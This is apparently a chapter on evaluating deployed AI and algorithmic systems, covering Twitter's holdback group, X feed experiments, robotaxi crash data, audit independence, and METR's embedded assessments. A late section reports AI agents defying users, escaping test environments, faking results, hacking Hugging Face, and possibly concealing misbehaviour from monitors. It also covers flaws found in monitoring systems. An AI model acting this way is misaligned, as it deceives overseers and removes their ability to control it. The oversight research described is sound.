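An organisation that switches a system on for everyone on the same day may have only its own past to compare with. In an interrupted time series, the assessor projects the earlier trend forward. If late transfers had been falling by two a month and stood at 38 just before launch, the projection for six months later is 26. A count of 34 is eight more than expected, although a before-and-after comparison would show a fall of four. The method assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else, such as the triage rules, changed at the same time. It is usually the weakest of the four designs, and the one still available after a hurried launch.

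### Twitter's long-running holdback group

Twitter set up a holdback group in 2016, when it began using machine learning to choose and order the posts on people's home timelines. It picked 1% of its users worldwide at random and left them with the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Four years later, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to find out whether the algorithm favoured some politicians over others. The researchers worked for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant.

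They compared the holdback group with a sample of 4% of other accounts, which had the personalised timeline unless their owners had opted out. The Conversation gives the sizes of the two groups as 11.6 million and 46.5 million users. The researchers measured reach, which is the number of people in a group who encountered at least one post from a given set. An encounter meant that at least half of the post stayed on the screen for half a second. They then calculated

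amplification = (share of personalised group reached ÷ share of holdback group reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 3% of the personalised group in a day and 2% of the holdback group, the amplification is 50%.

The main analysis covered 3,634 accounts of elected legislators in seven countries from April 1 to August 15, 2020, and counted only readers in each legislator's own country. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than the largest one on the left. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and the United Kingdom, where it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

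Being in government doesn't explain this pattern, since the Conservatives were in power in Britain and in opposition in Canada. Where far-left or far-right parties had substantial representation, the algorithm generally amplified them less than moderate parties.

But when Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. For example, two parties might have two politicians each, and an algorithm might double every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. If each party's politicians have separate audiences in the holdback group, each party reaches 200 people there. In a personalised group of the same size, one party's politicians might both reach the same 200 people, while the other's reach two separate sets of 200. The first party's amplification would be zero and the second's 100%, although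 the algorithm treated all four politicians alike. The headline result therefore reflects the breadth of a party's combined audience, and isn't evidence that the algorithm promotes a politician for being on the right.

The results for American news were weaker. Under one organisation's ratings of media bias, partisan outlets got more amplification than centrist ones, and the right got slightly more than the left. Under another organisation's ratings, the partisan left had unusually low amplification (10.5%), and most other categories were close to one another. The two sets of ratings disagree mostly about outlets on the left, so the finding depends partly on whose ratings are used.

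The experiment also couldn't show why the right gained more. Differences in how parties use Twitter may be the reason, but the researchers only compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm. To find the cause, Twitter would have had to vary one part of the algorithm at a time. The algorithm also kept changing during the experiment, partly because Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve it. The study measured reach, which is only exposure, and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

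### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a later field experiment on the same platform that did measure opinions. The researchers ran it in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. They didn't need the company's help because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

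About three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, which allowed two experiments at once, one testing the effect of switching the algorithm on and the other the effect of switching it off. In each experiment, the comparison group kept the feed it already had.

| Change compared with people who kept their feed | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
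| Puts Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Doesn't view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The effects of switching on are modest and uncertain. The 95% interval for policy priorities, for instance, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

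Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what people did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations, and some began to follow conservative activists. People who later switch to the chronological feed still follow those accounts, so they still see their posts. A rival explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who hadn't. The asymmetry survived adjustment for age, education and similar traits, but the researchers can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

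An experiment that switches a system off today may miss lasting effects of its earlier use, because it doesn't recreate the world in which the system was never switched on. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. That result doesn't rule out a lasting effect from years of earlier use. Similarly, turning off a hospital's model for a month might not reveal its full effect if nurses had already changed their habits.

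### When the untreated group is affected too

A comparison group should be unaffected by the system being tested. Twitter's holdback group was affected, because people in it saw posts that users with the personalised timeline had found and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the two groups more alike, so their study probably underestimated the algorithm's effect.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose the hospital randomly turns on alarms for 1,000 patients and withholds them from another 1,000 on the same wards. Before the trial, 40 patients in every 1,000 had a late transfer. The alarms draw nurses towards the first group, where late transfers fall to 30, and away from the second, where they rise to 50. The trial's estimate is therefore 20 fewer late transfers per 1,000 patients. But the two groups together have 80 late transfers, as many as they would have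 had without the alarms, so the alarms only changed which patients were transferred late.

The hospital can avoid this by randomising whole wards that don't share staff. Doing so makes the sample less informative, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* patients on each ward and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the effective sample size is the total number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 20 wards of 500 patients and a correlation of just 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. Patients who move between wards can still carry the effect with them.

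### Predictions that change the outcome

A model's accuracy becomes hard to measure once people act on its predictions. Of the 1,000 patients the hospital's model flagged, 300 would have got worse if it had not flagged them. Staff responded and prevented 200 of those cases, so the record shows 1,000 flagged patients, of whom 100 got worse. The model's precision, the share of its flags that prove correct, therefore appears to be 10% when it is really 30%. Recorded precision falls as staff prevent more cases, and it would be zero if they prevented all 300.

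An assessor who relied on the record might advise the hospital to switch off a model that prevents 200 cases per 1,000 alarms. Retraining the model on the same record could cause harm that is harder to notice, because the new version would learn that patients with these symptoms seldom get worse and might stop flagging them.

The opposite error is worse because it makes a harmful model look good. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die whatever their doctors do, when only 60 would die with full treatment. The doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from all 100, and 95 die. The model's recorded precision is then 95% instead of 60%, and 35 avoidable deaths count as correct predictions. Predictive policing can also produce records that seem to confirm its predictions. Suppose two districts have 100 offences each, and the model sends patrols to one of them.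 If police detect 40% of offences there and 20% in the other district, they will record 40 offences in the first and 20 in the second. Epic's sepsis alerts may also have made themselves look slightly more accurate, by prompting clinicians to place the orders that defined a case.

Logging what the staff did is useful but not enough, because an assessor can't simply leave out the patients whom staff treated, who were probably the sickest. The cleanest solution is to run the model silently before launch, when nobody can act on its predictions. After launch, the hospital could withhold alarms from 100 flagged patients at random and count how many get worse. That would give an estimate of about 30%, plus or minus nine percentage points, but about 20 of those patients would get worse when an alarm could have prevented it. Few ethics committees would accept that, which is a good reason to measure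 before launch. A bank can experiment more freely, by lending small sums to a random 1% of the applicants its model rejects and seeing how many repay.

### What driving data can support

Nobody randomly assigns journeys to automated and human drivers, so researchers have to judge automated driving mostly from operational records. Three American sources support very different conclusions, although they appear to measure much the same thing.

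The first is California's disengagement reports, which count the times a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The department did not design the reports for comparing companies. They leave out simulations, tests in other states and services with a deployment permit, such as Waymo's robotaxis. A company could also lower its count without making its cars safer, by testing on easier streets or telling its drivers to intervene later.

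California abandoned these reports in April 2026. Companies now file monthly and quarterly reports on miles driven, hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The second source is national. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, so the agency doesn't adjust the counts for exposure. A company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes only because it learns about more of them. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, presented a breakdown of 1,493 of the crashes, with slides stating that the agency was making no safety claims.

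The third source, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that combines crashes with miles. The researchers started with 1,692 records from NHTSA's reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or no real crash had occurred. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

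Waymo was the only company with usable mileage figures. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

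This result depends heavily on the filtering. Teoh and colleagues judged fewer than a fifth of the driverless Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report. Counting all of them would give about 7 crashes per million miles and make the cars look much more dangerous than human drivers. The judgements were subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. Still, they would have to have missed about 136 reportable crashes, more than twice as many as they found, to erase the difference from human drivers, and that seems unlikely.

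Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of reported injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without that increase, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles crossing paths at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

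Another problem with the IIHS study, raised by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that automated cars often drive empty and so have fewer people in them to injure. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. The company doesn't yet report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

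There is strong evidence that these cars crash less often on these streets, but their effect on the number of people injured also depends on how passengers would have travelled otherwise. Robotaxi trips prevent injury crashes when they replace human driving, but may add them when they replace bus rides or walks. At Waymo's rates, a million robotaxi miles add 0.67 injury crashes, and removing a million human-driven miles prevents 3.77. By this rough calculation, the service reduces injury crashes if more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving, but the actual share can't be determined from the crash data.

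### Four mismatches and an evaluation contract

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use these driving records to argue more generally that data can be accurate and useful for monitoring but still fail to support a comparison between systems. They describe four kinds of mismatch between data and claim, and propose that evaluators address each one in an "evaluation contract".

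| Mismatch | Example from driving | What the contract must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event isn't the quality claimed | Crash counts omit a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance | The capability, and why the outcome represents it |
| Exposure: the count lacks a suitable denominator | Most companies don't publish their mileage | The opportunities for the event to occur |
| Domain: conditions differ from those in the claim | Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways | The places, users and conditions that the claim covers |
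| Capture: the records differ in what they catch | Waymo reports scrapes that human drivers would ignore | How somebody detects, defines and records each event |

Dividing incidents by miles driven can still give a misleading rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents by 23.4 million automated miles to get 1.67 per million, but the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several places. Comparisons can also mislead when the rates use different units. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure makes its cars look worse than they are.

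What gets recorded about an incident depends on companies' honesty as well as their sensors. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2023 crash in which a car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging began. The briefing also notes that the department knew about robotaxis stuck in traffic only from social media and the news.

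An evaluation contract starts with a claim, from which the evaluator works out what evidence is needed. Waymo's data can support the claim that its driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, but not the broader claim that "robotaxis are safer than people", which would also cover freeways, snow and other companies' cars. Lin and colleagues want developers to settle these requirements before deployment, because missing mileage data may be impossible to recover afterwards. They also require the contract to state who controls the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is. This matters because the operator usually has both the best data and the greatest interest in the result.

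The contract proposed by Lin and colleagues is sensible but untested. They describe it as conceptual and leave its use outside driving to further research. It can make a comparison fair but can't establish cause, so a hospital would still need one of the four designs to learn whether its model had saved lives. Better reporting would remove some of the mismatches. In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location from every company and a single up-to-date record of each crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore cover every company that reports, but intersection crashes can become a smaller share of all crashes even while the total rises.

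### Slow effects without a clean comparison

All four designs can fail when an effect builds up over years and reaches almost everyone. Suppose chatbots are making students' essays more alike. This can't be seen in a single essay, so the assessor has to compare how similar the essays are within a group that uses chatbots and within a group that doesn't. A holdback group would work at first. But after a few years, its members will have read textbooks, articles and classmates' essays that chatbots helped to write, and their own essays may have become more alike too. The measured difference between the groups can then shrink even as the effect grows.

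Loss of skill is also hard to see because a working system hides it. Nurses who rely on the hospital's model may perform as well as ever until the day it fails. The hospital could test them on cases without the model once a year, starting before launch. If their average score fell from 80% to 74% over five years, the model would be one possible cause, along with staff turnover and shorter training. A slow decline has no sudden break for an interrupted time series to detect. Hospitals that never bought the model might serve as a comparison, but they may be poorer, and their new nurses may have trained with similar models elsewhere.

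The assessor can still narrow the possibilities. If the model caused the decline, scores should have fallen most on the tasks it performs and among the nurses who use it most. Scores might also recover after a few months of practice without the model, although the experiment on X showed that an effect can outlast its cause. If turnover and training could together explain between one and four of the six lost points, and nothing else changed, the model accounts for between two and five. This range is wide, but it is more useful to the hospital's board than a precise figure that depends on one unproven assumption.

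Launch offers the best chance of a clean comparison. In 2020, Twitter could answer a question about politics because it had set aside its holdback group in 2016, when the new timeline began. A company that gives a system to everyone at once can't create such a group later, because everyone it could choose has already used the system.

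## Who may inspect the record

Nobody outside Twitter could have measured how its algorithm amplified politicians, because only the company knew which accounts were in the holdback group. In most assessments after deployment, the system's operator similarly has the fullest record of what happened, and it usually has the most to lose from a bad verdict.

A model's maker can mislead the public without anyone lying if it may choose which assessments to publish. Suppose the maker of the hospital's model hires three honest assessors, and the model is so close to the required standard that each has an even chance of passing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The maker can therefore usually publish a truthful report that shows a pass.

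### What each inspector can see, publish and compel

| Inspector | Can usually see | Can publish | Can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Almost everything, including training | What the company approves | Only what managers agree to |
| Contracted assessor | What the contract allows | What the contract allows, often after redactions | Nothing, but can resign and say why |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its findings, apart from protected secrets | Documents, answers and sometimes changes |
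| Outside researcher | Public outputs, donated data and the results of tests | Nearly anything, at some legal risk | Nothing, unless a law gives a right to data |
| User | Their own conversations or decisions | Their own story | In some countries, a copy of their personal data |

Internal teams can observe things that outsiders can't reconstruct later. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and while staff use them, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Diakopoulos argues that an internal audit's value for accountability depends on how powerful and independent the unit doing it is. When a product team checks its own product, he prefers to call it an evaluation rather than an audit.

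Outsiders need different levels of access for different questions. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and read outputs, which is enough to run the hospital test with pairs of invented patients. White-box access adds the model's parameters, training procedures and source code. An auditor would want the parameters to test, for instance, whether a little retraining removes a chatbot's safeguards. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material such as the training data, which an investigator would need to learn why a model under-rates patients who arrive by ambulance. Diakopoulos adds that one company's permission may not be enough, because a deployer often builds on another developer's model.

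Regulators have the strongest powers but often lack the staff to use them. Public testers can also miss problems in the systems they test. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST's regular tests of facial recognition didn't measure demographic differences until outside researchers published an audit that did. When NIST did measure them, it found that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people 100 times as often as it did white men.

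### The case for outside audits

Raji and colleagues observe that journalists, academics and campaigners uncovered many of the best-known harms from algorithms. These investigations led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of some systems. But the laws and bills the paper reviews mostly tell companies to audit themselves or pay someone else to do it.

The paper gives several reasons to expect less from internal audits. Internal auditors tend to check what regulators and customers care about, because that is where the company could be liable. A maker of policing software will listen more to the police who buy it than to the residents of the streets they patrol. Auditors also tend to focus on problems that are easy to measure, and critics have accused several companies of concentrating on fairness metrics while neglecting privacy or whether the product works at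 all.

A company that inspects its own systems also has a conflict of interest. Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Facebook reportedly suppressed staff warnings about bias and misinformation. Hiring a consultant doesn't necessarily solve this. When the consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring company HireVue, HireVue controlled the publication process, and accounts of the audit's findings conflicted.

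Outsiders see less than insiders do. The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because it had thousands of its own patients' records, which a patients' group would not have had. Raji and colleagues accept this limit and propose giving outsiders more to work with. They surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection and found that five features vary: how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen afterwards. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account unless these features are designed with care. Their argument relies on an analogy with other industries, mostly American, which seems fair to me because the incentives are much the same.

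### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes audit-washing as using an inadequate audit to claim compliance with norms or laws, much as a company can use trivial environmental gestures to look green. According to the paper, a bad audit can do harm because it may excuse the conduct it was supposed to expose.

The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain an outside assessment, which compares the company's conduct with its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against Google several times during the same period.

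Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaign groups. In their scathing final report in July 2020, the auditors, Laura Murphy and Megan Cacace, called some of Facebook's decisions about Donald Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the report contained no binding commitments, covered only the United States, and had no predetermined standard for passing or failing. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to a road map without a vehicle. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all of them.

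The charge of audit-washing is much weaker against the Facebook audit than against one whose subject picks the question, sets the standard and controls publication. Murphy later wrote that the Facebook audit had produced important and tangible outcomes, which a crisis at the company had overshadowed. It also put damning findings on the public record, which most companies don't volunteer to do. The German Marshall Fund itself credits the auditors with independence. The audit's weakness was that nobody could make Facebook act on the findings, and a more independent auditor would have had the same problem.

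In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the most advanced models. Companies seldom make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. On this view, companies should publish the evidence so that the field can develop standards, and a trusted evaluator's private verdict is a poor substitute for publication.

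### METR inside Anthropic

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the non-profit METR explained that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. By early 2026 it was taking on that role in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies allowed more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

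The terms improved again in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic reasoned that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, whereas evaluators can look at that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions.

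OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data, a private version of the risk report and about 15 interviews | Whatever falls within each agreed scope |
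| Company's veto | Yes | No | No |
| Redactions | Allowed, but none made | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Allowed for confidential information |

The first column shows that a label such as "independent review" can cover a wide range of arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their work was fairly lightweight and that Anthropic could have stopped its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, which matters most when the model under review is about to go on sale.

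### What METR concluded in November

One of METR's main questions was how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is an impact of models already in use, because Anthropic's staff use them to build the next models. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

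METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. The models' scores on an index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, and that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

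METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR disagrees about the early warning threshold, a level of acceleration that Anthropic had set for itself, and thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

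The disagreement stems partly from differences between the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

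The public sentence was defensible, but a gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A reader who saw only the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than the company did. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, which is the best argument so far for this kind of access.

Redactions weaken METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it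 could and couldn't discuss.

That disclosure is valuable because readers at least know where evidence is missing. But METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. We could reasonably take a trusted evaluator's word for what clear evidence shows, but when experts who have seen the evidence are unsure how to interpret it, other experts need to see it too.

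In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged the redactions on criteria that included their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. Doing this every time would help readers tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company.

### The objection that METR is too close

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but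 a bank can't remove its supervisors.

The point about staffing is hard to dismiss. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's work, spent on a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts in its internal records. Money may help, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

The evidence on independence is mixed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and it publicly contradicted Anthropic three weeks after the new terms were announced. However, it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator finds something that should stop a profitable release. Evaluators' use of company laptops and desks is also slightly at odds with Anthropic's own criteria, under which they shouldn't depend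 on the company financially or operationally.

Wider access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company considering giving it deeper access has a legitimate reason to ask about its security.

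### Checking whether the record is complete

A company's log may be incomplete even if an assessor can read all of it. METR's proposal of October 14, 2026 addresses this by having the evaluator first survey the developer's internal record of misbehaviour by its models, then assess whether that record understates the risk.

In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, staff from METR and Redwood Research, one from each, found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's equivalent systems. METR has also warned that AI systems may begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

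An evaluator can estimate how many cases are missing from the record by staging some misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. Suppose a company has logged 40 cases of agents ignoring a restriction. The evaluator stages 20 similar cases, and the monitors catch 8 of them, or 40%. The 40 logged cases then suggest about 100 real ones. With so few staged cases, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the true number could be between about 60 and 210. The estimate also assumes that real cases are as easy to catch as staged ones, which would be false if a model conceals its misbehaviour.

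The evaluator needs the raw transcripts, the monitors themselves and staff who can speak freely, because a summary written by the company is not enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for serious incidents, METR also wants outside experts to lead or review the investigation and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR made the request after OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. By then, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results.

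Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) explains why occasional visits are not enough. It argues that a developer must be able to claim that training never rewarded a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it while in use inside the company, and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. An evaluator can check the claim about tests in two weeks. The other claims cover everything that happened over months, so Apollo asks for deep, ongoing access. Apollo would benefit commercially from such arrangements, but the argument holds no matter who does the evaluations.

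### A legal right to data in Europe

All of these arrangements require an invitation. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a legal right of access, but only to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover the hospital's model or the bank's.

For private data, a researcher applies to the national regulator where the platform is based. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to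 object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides.

A simpler route covers data that are already public, and researchers at non-profit bodies can use it too. In 2022, Raji and colleagues criticised the law for limiting access to academics.

In the Grok case, outsiders could count the images but not the women in them or the complaints those women made. A vetted researcher could ask X for records of complaints and deleted posts, and X could not refuse just because the records might be embarrassing.

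Results have been slow. The rules for private data took effect only on October 29, 2025, so the earliest applicants have had little more than a year for vetting, transfer, analysis and publication. The clearest results so far concern enforcement. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstacles to researchers. The fine shows that the right has some force, though a large platform was able to resist it for more than two years.

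### What deployers, providers and users don't pass on

Access to one company's record doesn't help when the evidence is spread across many companies. Suppose 50 employers use the same hiring software and it wrongly rejects 20 qualified people at each. If 5% of those people complain, each employer receives about one complaint and treats it as an isolated case. The software provider would recognise a pattern in all 50 complaints, but the employers don't forward them.

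Users, deployers and providers fail to report problems for different reasons. Users often don't know that software made the decision, or which company made the software. Deployers fear liability. Providers may know from one deployer that a model fails on certain cases, but not tell the others because it would hurt sales.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments connect three kinds of information: where companies have built a model into their products and how much they use it, what people do with those products, and what incidents and impacts follow. Connecting them matters because fifty complaints are a much higher rate if the software has judged 10,000 applicants than if it has judged 10 million. Currently, different companies hold the number of complaints and the number of applicants.

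The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, takes a more voluntary approach in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025). It asks providers to share usage information and user feedback, support research on effects on society, and report incidents and breaches of their policies. Companies are more likely to agree to this than to a government database, but they are also free to stop sharing when the numbers turn bad, which is when outsiders would most want to see them.

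### What would make an assessment independent

Independence has several parts, and an assessor can have some without the others.

| Condition | What would secure it | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Somebody other than the operator picks the assessor | Anthropic chose METR |
| Pay | A common fund pays a fixed rate | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Scope | The assessor chooses the questions and sees the raw records | Extensive internal data, but not unrestricted access |
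| Publication | No veto, with few redactions, all of them disclosed | No veto, but heavy redactions, which METR disclosed |
| Continued access | A law or contract that protects access after a bad report | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges |

The best evidence that auditors' reports depend on how they are chosen and paid comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which auditors were randomly assigned to some factories and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, while other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80%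 less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

The Gujarat audit scheme would be difficult to copy for advanced AI today. Pollution can be measured against a legal limit, and Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to assign them by lot. But very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and one of them, METR, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

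The hospital's position is easier because many statisticians could assess its model. It could let its patients' representatives choose one from a shortlist and agree the fee before any results exist. The contract could give the vendor 30 days to correct factual errors but no power to stop publication. It could also guarantee the assessor access to the logs for a further year, whatever the first report concludes.

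## From a finding to a decision

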